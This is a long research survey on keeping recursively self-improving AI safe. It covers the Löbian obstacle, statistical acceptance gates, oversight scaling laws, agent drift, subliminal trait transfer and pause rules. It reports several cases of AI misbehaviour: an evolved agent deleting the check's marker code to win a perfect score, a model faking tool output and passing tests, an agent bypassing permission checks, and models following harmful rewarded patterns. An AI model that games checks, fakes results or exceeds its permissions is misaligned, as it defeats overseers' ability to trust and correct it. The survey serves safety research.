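A machine that must prove a change useful before making it has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements cannot be proved because of Gödel's theorems, and proofs of many others would take too long to find. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much about it either. This is a weak reply, because engineers routinely adopt changes on good evidence without proof. A proof about reward in the real world is also only as reliable as the axioms it uses to describe that world, and nobody has an adequate set.

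### Why a system cannot certify its own reasoning

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a deeper problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle. The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* illustrates it with a toy model. Somebody either offers a program X chocolate, where saying yes represents safe behaviour, or shows X the code of another program and asks whether X accepts that program as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on.

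Suppose X answers yes to chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that the successor is a winner. X would then accept a perfect copy of itself only if arithmetic proved that X is a winner. That proof would imply that X never accepts a program N that refuses chocolate. But X rejects N only if arithmetic fails to prove that N is a winner, so arithmetic would have proved that it cannot prove some statement. An inconsistent system proves everything, so arithmetic would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. X therefore turns down its own copy, even though anyone who trusts arithmetic can see that X is a winner.

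In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) derived the obstacle for an agent that judges actions by expected utility. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests better ones. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some formal theory T, that the suggested action is at least as good as the fallback.

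Now let the suggestion be to install a successor with the same design. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take its own fallback action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, the agent needs a further principle for every statement φ of this kind:

(T proves φ) → φ

Löb's theorem (1955) is that T can prove this principle for a statement φ only if T already proves φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ constructed to mean "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose T proves the principle for φ.

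1. If T proves ψ, then T proves that "T proves ψ" implies φ. T can also verify that it has proved ψ, so it proves φ.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ". Combined with the principle, this gives "if T proves ψ, then φ".
3. That sentence is ψ, so T has proved ψ. By step 1, it proves φ.

An agent that adopted the principle anyway could therefore prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, so every action would pass its safety check.

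Fallenstein and Soares show the result of this self-trust using an agent that wants a button pressed but does not care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent using ordinary set theory cannot justify the delay, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle that blocks good changes therefore also prevents this mistake, and any repair must still prevent it.

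### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair uses a sequence of theories. Let T0 be standard set theory, let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, and so on up to T7. An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, because T7 includes the assumption that whatever T6 proves is true. T6 lacks that assumption about itself, so the successor can prove less than its designer could. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T0 and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

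Designers could start the ladder at a trillion steps, so the limit on rewrites may never matter in practice. But each generation would still be logically weaker than the one before, which is odd for a process of self-improvement.

Fallenstein and Soares report a better repair from earlier work, which uses an ascending sequence of theories instead of a descending one. Each theory trusts the next, but only about claims that something holds at every time step, where a computation can check each step. If the environment is computable, one such claim is that, for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t. An agent of this kind can justify rewrites indefinitely. The trust does not cover claims that something will eventually happen, such as the button being pressed. This seems a good trade-off for safety, because people mostly want a successor never to do certain things.

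Other repairs change the logic or reduce the system's freedom. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem does not hold. The theorem follows from three standard rules and self-referential sentences, so any such logic has to weaken one of these. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests, among other things, restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. This is the easiest repair to use, but the machine then can't improve the parts it can't rewrite. Limiting computing power does not avoid the problem, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for programs with bounded resources.

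All of this concerns a successor that reasons much like its designer, but a smarter successor raises another problem. If an agent could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in abstract terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces. They argue that the usual theory of expected utility fails to reflect the principle, whereas formal proofs can, because a proof can cover whatever the successor does without specifying its actions. They also think real systems are unlikely ever to act on proofs alone.

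### Trust based on probability

Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that assigns probabilities instead of demanding proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this observation, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They look for conditions under which a property "tiles", meaning that the agent has no motive to change it later.

In Demski and colleagues' first result, an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a later self. Their second result, for an agent that makes one decision at a time, also assumes that the agent's separate choices never work against each other, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They present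 the results as sketches that are still far from giving practical advice.

Probability may not remove the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares point out that one probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle has the paradox in almost the same form. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a method of estimating quantities from incomplete arguments could plausibly trust itself without running into Löb's theorem, but nobody yet knows in enough detail how such a method would work.

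Tiling preserves bad properties as well as good ones. An agent with a harmful goal and no wish to change it satisfies the definition.

### An error budget in place of proof

Statistical versions of the Gödel machine accept some chance of a mistake but limit it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, require evidence that a change raises the average score on a chosen test. The developer sets a total error budget, say 5%, for the life of the process. Before each test, the developer freezes the candidate and the current system and sets aside part of the budget, which is used up even if the candidate fails. Both systems then attempt the same freshly drawn tasks. The candidate replaces the current system only if it scores higher by more than a threshold, which depends on the share of the budget set aside.

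If each test has at most its allotted chance of accepting a useless change, the chance of ever accepting one is at most the sum of those allotments, even if the tests are not independent. This guarantee assumes that the tests, the data and the record of the error budget work as declared, so the system must not be able to alter them.

Suppose a laboratory expects to test 100 changes. If it allowed a 5% error on each and all 100 were useless, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. Splitting the 5% evenly leaves 0.05% for each change and keeps the total chance just under 5%. The evidence for each change then has to be stronger. Wu and colleagues give a number of test tasks that is enough for one simple test,

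n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where μ is the true gain in score, α is the error allowed for this change, and β is the chance of missing a real improvement. The table sets β at 10%.

| Changes sharing the 5% budget | Error allowed for each | Tasks to confirm a 2-point gain | Tasks to confirm a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 53,000 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 73,000 | 2,900 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 91,000 | 3,700 |
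| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 126,000 | 5,000 |

Going from one change to 100 raises the evidence needed per change by about 70%, which is manageable. The size of the gain matters far more, because halving it quadruples the number of tasks needed. Confirming ten gains of 2 points takes about 730,000 tasks in total, while confirming a single gain of 20 points takes about 530. More efficient tests would reduce these numbers, but small gains would still need many more tasks than large ones. A statistical gate on its own therefore encourages developers to take large steps, even though iterative correction needs small ones.

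A developer who does not know how many changes there will be can give the kth test a share of 5%/(k(k+1)). The total never exceeds 5%, but the hundredth test gets only about 0.0005%. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence each test can provide has a fixed upper limit, a process with a finite lifetime budget will accept only finitely many changes.

### How the statistical gates performed

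Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to a program for numerical integration. When a quick check on eight tasks decided which changes to accept, 76.5% of the sequences accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick check. The budget required about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test on each change, with no overall budget, also accepted no such changes and needed fewer evaluations than the error budget.

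In a second set of simulations, the overall budget reduced the share of sequences with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. It also lowered final scores in every setting, because it rejected more good changes. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that did nothing, so it prevented very little harm.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image classifier. The first candidate beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 test draws, and the gate accepted it. The second, trained from the first, had scored 0.4 points higher in development but showed no gain on the fresh draws, so the gate rejected it. This shows the procedure can run, but two decisions are too few to tell how often it would be wrong over hundreds of decisions. Wu and colleagues treat their earlier, longer training runs as only exploratory.

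Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested the approach on agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflows. They ran two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate for 900 rounds each. One accepted no changes, and the other accepted three, worth roughly 27 to 29 points each. Each dataset had only 200 validation questions. With a 5% budget split evenly over 30 rounds, the simple test on 200 questions would accept only observed gains above about 25 points, which probably explains most of the result.

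Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of accepting even one. In their tests, 46% of the changes that a greedy gate accepted brought no improvement, compared with 3% for TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final score. These results make it a better tool for ordinary engineering.

It is much less suitable as a safety guarantee. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues set a limit that allowed 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more, though the actual results were far better. Tolerating small losses also allows performance to decline in small steps. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software in which this statistical form of drift is called "bio-creep". TRUST also loosens its standard as accepted changes accumulate, so the next change can pass more easily after a long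 run of successes.

Both gates certify only average performance, so a successor can score two points better on average and still do something disastrous once in 10,000 runs. To rule out a failure rate that high with a 0.05% chance of error, a laboratory would need about 76,000 runs without a single failure, and those runs would have to resemble real use.

### What cheap proofs change

AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs with little effort, which removes much of the practical objection to Schmidhuber's machine. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models justifies another look at self-modifying programs. If every modification must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes.

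A laboratory can also mostly avoid the Löbian obstacle by keeping the proof checker where the system can't modify it. People have independent reasons to trust the checker, so the system never has to prove its own reasoning sound. The system can't improve the checker, but a good checker is small and seldom needs improving. This arrangement suits the ordinary software in the process, such as the sandbox, the permission system and the code that runs training.

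For example, Claude Mythos Preview sped up training code, and a proof could show that the faster code computes the same result as the original for every input. That would be an advance on testing, but the proof would cover only the code. The laboratory could still use that code to train a much stronger successor, so the size of the next gain would be as uncertain as before.

### Saying what "safe" means

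A trained network is a definite mathematical function, so any precise claim about its outputs is either true or false. Stating the right claim is the hard part, and researchers call this the specification problem. They can define exactly what it means for a small change in an image to leave the network's answer the same, but nobody knows how to define "does not deceive its operators", which depends on what the operators believe and would want to know.

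*The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) quotes Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, as saying that safety "can only be defined with respect to the values" of a system's users and beneficiaries. Creighton adds that researchers can mostly set this question aside when working on the technical problems. That is reasonable for someone studying Löb's theorem, but a laboratory that requires a proof of safety has to decide what the proof must show.

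In practice, a proof would cover something narrower than safety, for instance that an agent never opens a network connection. The agent could still write private data to a file that another program uploads. Statistical gates have the same weakness. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, gets a high score for finishing the task, and stores the bypass as a reusable skill. If the score ignores permissions, more test data only strengthens the statistical case for accepting the change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot repair a badly chosen objective.

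The classification that Chen and colleagues use takes the objective as given and does not cover whether it is still the right one. A large capability gain makes that question harder. People write a specification by listing the harms they can foresee from systems they know, and a much more capable successor may be able to cause harm in ways they didn't foresee. The proof would still be valid, but the property it guarantees might no longer be enough to keep people safe.

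## Testing a successor before it replaces its predecessor

When nobody can prove that a successor is safe, the laboratory has to test it. The laboratory freezes the candidate, then runs both the candidate and the current system on the same tasks in an isolated environment. It compares how capable each system is and how often each does something harmful, then accepts the candidate, rejects it, or repairs and retests it.

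Gong and colleagues write the safety comparison as a difference:

change in risk = r(successor; J, E) − r(predecessor; J, E)

Here r is the rate of one kind of harm, J is the judge that scores the behaviour, and E is the test environment. J and E must be the same for both systems. If the laboratory switches to a stricter judge between versions, an unchanged system will look more dangerous, and a more lenient judge can hide a real decline in safety. Each kind of harm needs its own rate, because in a combined rate a fall in privacy leaks could offset a rise in sabotage.

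Even a fair comparison leads to some wrong decisions. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that safeguards on self-modifying agents cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The agents changed less often but were no better at telling good changes from bad ones. The tests used to choose updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

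### How a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system

Checking an answer often takes less ability than producing it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods that try to use this. In debate, two strong systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them, so the judge only has to see which objections hold up. In a prover-verifier game, a strong system learns to give answers that a weak one can check. In self-critique, a model looks for flaws in its own work. Recursive reward modelling trains a model to predict people's preferences, uses it to help train a stronger model, and repeats the process. Developers can also train a strong system on a weak one's judgements. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023, and Anthropic's research agents later tried to improve it.

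Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight weakens as the capability gap widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faced an opponent that was trying to defeat it. Each player got a rating, as in chess, and the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. The chance is 50% if the ratings are equal, 36% if the opponent is 100 points ahead, 24% at 200 points and 9% at 400.

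Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. Because a model's skill at one game can differ from its general ability, they fitted lines for each game relating general ability to skill as overseer and as opponent. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

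| Game | What the overseer must do | How more capable models change the game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden enemy | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after three rounds of argument | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The attacker improves faster | 10.0% |
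| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | The overseer improves, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

These estimates assume the most favourable number of intermediate overseers. Debate has the highest success rate only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so it adds almost nothing at this gap. Success rates are even lower for wider gaps.

The estimates apply to a successor that is trying to defeat the check. They do not show how often an overseer would miss an accidental fault in a cooperative system, which is probably the more common case. The models played hostile roles because a prompt told them to, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. In the code game, more capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but these were no harder to spot. The overseers' success rate in that game therefore fell partly because the attackers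 were better programmers.

### Several small steps against one large one

A laboratory can divide a wide capability gap among a chain of overseers, each approving the next, as Bowkis and colleagues describe. The chain works only if every check succeeds, so Engels and colleagues calculate its overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for each stage.

In the simplest version of their model, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Let D be the total gap, n the number of equal steps, and a the overseer's advantage when both sides have the same general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

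1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))^n

The table applies this formula to a total gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 17% | 4% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Small steps help only if the overseer has an advantage. Without one, an overseer loses half its contests even against an equal, and every extra step is another chance to lose. Small steps help considerably when the advantage is large and the gap is wide. If the gap is 1,000 points and the advantage is 800, one large step succeeds 24% of the time, while five smaller steps all succeed 86% of the time.

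The best number of steps differs between the games in the same way. It rises with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where overseers improve faster than their opponents. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but one step is best for larger gaps because the attackers have overtaken the reviewers.

The model gives a pessimistic estimate for small steps because it assumes that every successor is a determined opponent, however little it differs from the last one. If small changes seldom create hostile systems, extra steps add less risk than the table shows. Even so, a laboratory that takes small steps also needs to give its overseers advantages that do not depend on intelligence, such as access to the successor's reasoning and internal activity, saved copies, and the right to rerun any test thousands of times.

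Errors pass along a chain because each system that is approved goes on to check the next one. Even an honest system can pass on a mistake, for instance by writing a flawed test that all later overseers use. Multiplying the chances for each stage assumes that the stages are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make errors either compound or shrink. People can guard against inherited mistakes by keeping some tests that no system in the chain wrote or scored.

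The risk of losing control also depends on how often systems are replaced. If each replacement carries a chance p of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control falls to half after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) replacements. At p = 2%, that is about 34 replacements, which take more than eight years at one every three months and less than three years at one a month. A laboratory that replaces its systems three times as often needs checks that reduce p to about a third of its previous value to stay equally safe over a year.

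### Where a harmful change can persist

A successor can also become less safe without intending to defeat its overseer. Gong and colleagues describe six ways this can happen: a system's priorities can shift, errors can build on earlier errors, bad information can contaminate its stored experience, its safety properties can erode, the standard for choosing updates can become distorted, and other systems can inherit a fault.

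They also sort the risks by the part of the system that keeps a change or passes it on. This grouping is more useful to a tester because it shows which parts to check.

| Part of the system | Example of a harmful change |
|---|---|
| Memory, skills, tools and workflows | A customer-service agent learns that refunds bring good ratings |
| The model's weights | Further training on programming weakens refusals |
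| Evaluation and feedback | The top score goes to a system that disabled the check |
| Hardware and basic software | An automatic chip repair passes its tests but weakens access control |
| The improvement process | A new rule for accepting skills leaves out the security check |

The main drift experiments so far cover only the first three rows. The last row may be the most serious, because one bad change to the improvement process affects every later update.

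### Memory, tools and workflows

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from ordinary work. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Adding these strategies to the agent's prompt lowered its refusal rate on requests for harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. The baseline was an empty memory, so part of the drop in refusals may come from adding any long block of coding advice to the prompt.

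An agent can also infer the wrong goal from its past successes. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and their ratings. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often copied highly rated actions even when this harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, no model gave an unsafe answer.

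An agent's memory can cause it to fail suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer service rounds, an agent stayed safe until about round 60, then quickly became unsafe. Just before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A monthly safety test run a few hours before such a failure could find nothing wrong. Laboratories should therefore also test after unusual events, such as a high rating for an action that broke a rule.

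A tool that a model builds for one task can create risks when the model reuses it in another. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks, the first harmless and the second security-sensitive. On average, the models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool they had built for the first was insecure or because they reused a sound tool carelessly. In a separate test, agents had to decide whether to adopt public software after the researchers had inserted malicious code into it. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of this software.

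Changing only an agent's workflow can also make it less safe. An automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of a coding agent. The agent originally wrote one answer, but by the end it wrote three and chose one. The new workflow looked harmless, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The agent tended to choose detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

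Longer runs suggest that this loss of safety does not reverse by itself. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents on simulated household tasks every 20 steps as they learned from experience. Attacks on the agents soon succeeded much more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further.

These experiments show that drift can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that nobody has established how common drift is without an attacker. A proper test would need harmless candidate updates, a fixed set of safety questions, and records of both accepted and rejected updates. Gong and colleagues suggest adding a control in which researchers start two copies of an agent from the same state, give them the same tasks, and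 let only one save what it learns.

### Changes to the weights

When a model trains on its own output, safety seems to decline gradually. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. They trained two small models for 200 steps and tested their safety every 10 steps. Safety fell steadily, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. After training, an agent that used a computer and chose its own practice tasks no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

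A model can also pass on traits through data that appear unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a "student", an unmodified copy of the same model, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

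Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it misbehave in other areas. They then used it as a teacher, having it produce lists of numbers from which they removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. A student model trained on those lists gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of comparison models. When the student was trained on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

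The effect depends on the two models having the same origin. Suppose they start with identical weights and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount v. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student's training minimises squared error, a small step towards the teacher's output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

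v · JᵀJv = |Jv|²

which cannot be negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and nearly always moves it partly towards it. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for one small training step, though real training takes many.

"Subliminal Learning" showed that a model can acquire a trait by training on number lists generated by another model with that trait, even though the lists never mention it. Transmission between different base models mostly failed. Showing a model the lists without training on them also had no effect, so an AI reviewer that reads the data would probably not find the trait. Developers often build a successor from the same base as the model that wrote its training data, so the successor could acquire that model's traits. In that case, inspecting the data is not enough, and the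 laboratory also has to record which model produced it and how safe that model was.

The effect may be less important in large training runs. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the animal experiments on small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a training method that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and learning a small addition to them. Transmission was strongest with additions of moderate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, as companies normally do in major runs.

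The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is somewhat too strong, because LoRA is probably not the whole explanation. Cloud and colleagues also found transmission in a small image classifier. Nief and colleagues could not test whether LoRA accounts for the results on GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. The traits were also mostly simple. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider this a limitation and call for research on more complex traits.

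The fragility that Nief and colleagues found also makes testing harder. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal about 50% of the time when given the same opening instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time when given none. If a trait depends on context in this way, a successor could pass a test under one set of instructions and show the trait under another. Tests should therefore include the exact instructions the system will be given when it is in use.

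### When the highest score goes to a cheat

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that improves a coding agent by testing changes to its code. The system starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its code. The modified agent joins the archive if it can still edit programs.

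Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the share solved on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models behind the agents did not change, so the gains came entirely from better tools and workflows.

The size of the gain depended on which model used the new code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in the original run, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the starting agent 19%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 33% and 23%. The same edits raised the score by about 40 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 with o3-mini, so a laboratory has to remeasure the effect of a change to an agent's tools whenever it changes the model.

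Rejecting every version that scores worse would also have been a mistake. In rounds 4 and 56, an agent scored below its parent but led to a descendant that beat all earlier agents. A laboratory can keep such versions in an archive for research without deploying them.

The clearest example of cheating came from a separate run meant to fix a safety problem. On long tasks, Claude sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never used, including reports that tests had passed. The researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked the tool's output. Over 150 rounds, the system searched for agents that faked tool output less.

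One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but real fix. Another got a perfect score after only two changes because it had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without markers, the check could not detect faked output, so a laboratory that picked the highest score would have chosen the agent that disabled the check. The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents and report that cheating was more common when agents could see it.

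This was one run with three test tasks per agent, so it gives little idea of how often such cheating occurs. The researchers caught it because they kept every version and could read the edits. Tests should compare what a system reports with records it cannot alter, and someone should read the change when a score suddenly becomes perfect.

Gong and colleagues propose a way to measure whether selecting among candidate successors favours the more harmful ones. Suppose one of two candidates acts harmfully in 10% of tests and the other in 30%, for an average of 20%. If a laboratory chooses the second because it is better at programming, selection alone has raised the rate of harmful behaviour ten percentage points above the average. To calculate this, the laboratory has to test the rejected candidates for safety too.

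### Measuring drift over many cycles

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combined several signs of drift into one number and used it to stop a process of repeated improvement. Their Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answer with its first one:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term measures one kind of difference, and "distribution" refers to changes across a series of answers. The researchers used 18 trial tasks to set the weights and a limit of 0.44 for the index. They then had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improve its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles, stopping if the index passed the limit or the answers broke certain rules.

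| Type of task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

Truthfulness improved least and drifted most. All 170 broken rules concerned truthfulness, and more than half involved made-up facts. One reason may be that repeated revision improves how an answer reads more than its accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which revision improved fluency more than accuracy.

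Early improvements involved little drift. The ratio of quality to drift started near 1, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, and then levelled off. Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, when most of the benefit has been gained.

This is weak evidence about drift in goals. Each cycle only gave the model a new prompt with feedback on its last answer, so its weights did not change. The index measures changes in text, so correcting a wrong answer counts as drift, while a model with new goals and an unchanged writing style would score close to zero. There was no comparison run without the safeguards, so their effect is unknown. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles.

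The method compares every cycle with the original system. This is its most useful part, because it makes gradual drift far easier to detect. Suppose a system acts harmfully in 1% of tests and each successor raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. To have a 90% chance of detecting one such increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a laboratory would need about 180,000 trials of each version. After ten steps the rate is 2%, and a comparison with the original needs only about 2,500 trials of each. The laboratory therefore has to keep the original system and its tests in working order. The comparison will not reveal any misalignment the original system already had.

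### How the tests themselves fail

Systems can reach the maximum score on safety tests, as they do on capability tests. Two systems that refuse every crude request for a weapon may respond very differently to a subtle one.

Replacing an old test with a harder one prevents comparison with earlier versions. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping the old tests and also running the saved predecessor on the new ones. Otherwise, a laboratory may blame the latest update for an older fault that nobody had tested for.

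Realistic or unfamiliar tests make it harder for a successor to behave well only when it recognises a test, but a more capable model can pick up on smaller clues. Models can also mistake real use for a test, as Claude did when it attacked real organisations.

Safeguards built for one system may not work for its successor. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that learns to alter the test program instead of directly bypassing a permission check. The old test detects only the bypass, so it reports no problem. SAHOO's limit has a similar weakness because it was derived from runs of only three cycles but was applied to runs of up to 20.

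Changes that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. An agent's new memory might contain a way around a restriction, but the agent might lack the permission needed to use it. A later update might then grant that permission for a good reason. A laboratory that tests each change separately would approve both, so it has to test the complete system with the memory, tools and permissions it will have when deployed.

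### Accepting, repairing or rejecting

Repair lets the laboratory keep the capability gain, but the simple repairs that Shao and colleagues tried worked only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the optimised workflow raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Each repair recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

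Warning models to check outside software for danger worked much better, raising one model's refusals from 7.3% to 69%. This suggests that the model could already recognise many of the threats but did not check for them without a prompt. A system is probably easier to repair when it has a safety skill it does not use than when it has lost that skill.

After a repair, the laboratory should repeat the whole comparison, including the capability tests, because the repair also changes the system. Gong and colleagues also recommend letting the repaired system continue to learn for a while in isolation, to see whether the fault returns. If an agent has turned a bad lesson into a tool or used it to write training data, deleting the original memory will not remove the tool or the data.

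It makes sense to reject a successor if it is less safe than the original and repair has not restored the lost safety, or if the tests can no longer measure how capable it is. The person or system that proposed the change should not make this decision. Because safety tests can miss so much, a laboratory should initially use an accepted successor only where it cannot alter the next successor's training or tests.

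### From small systems to frontier training

The failures most likely to carry over to frontier systems are those that come from selection, because any process that rewards a score can favour a system that raises it in the wrong way, whatever the size of the model. The memory experiments also included some of the strongest models of 2025, and their capability did not reliably prevent failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to follow a harmful pattern of past success, and GPT-5 was the least likely.

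Results on changes to weights are harder to apply to frontier models. The Absolute-Zero models that declined during self-training were small, and some started directly from pretraining without the usual safety training. Frontier companies add safety training and can repeat it after each round, so their models may decline less. But these companies also change far more at once, which makes a decline harder to trace. None of the drift experiments followed a full sequence in which one frontier model helped train the next from the beginning.

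A company could run part of that experiment with little risk. It could give a model a harmless, unusual preference, use the model to generate data for a small version of its real training process, and check whether the successor has the preference. If the preference appears, the company would know that its filters can also miss a harmful trait. If not, the company could repeat the test using the same base model, and then training all the weights, to find out which part of the process blocked the preference.

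## Deciding when to stop and making the stop hold

When a laboratory rejects an unsafe successor, the process that built it keeps running and may produce another within weeks. The people in charge may have to slow that process until their checks catch up, or halt it. Either will be easier if they have already agreed on the conditions for doing so.

### What a stopping rule has to fix

According to Anthropic, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also has to specify which activities stop. The table gives one possible set of answers for a single company.

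| Decision | A possible answer | The danger of leaving it open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A successor's gain falls outside the range forecast before training, or the tests can no longer measure it | Staff argue about the evidence while the process runs |
| Who decides | Anyone on duty can impose a short halt; only an outside reviewer can lift it | Each manager expects somebody else to act |
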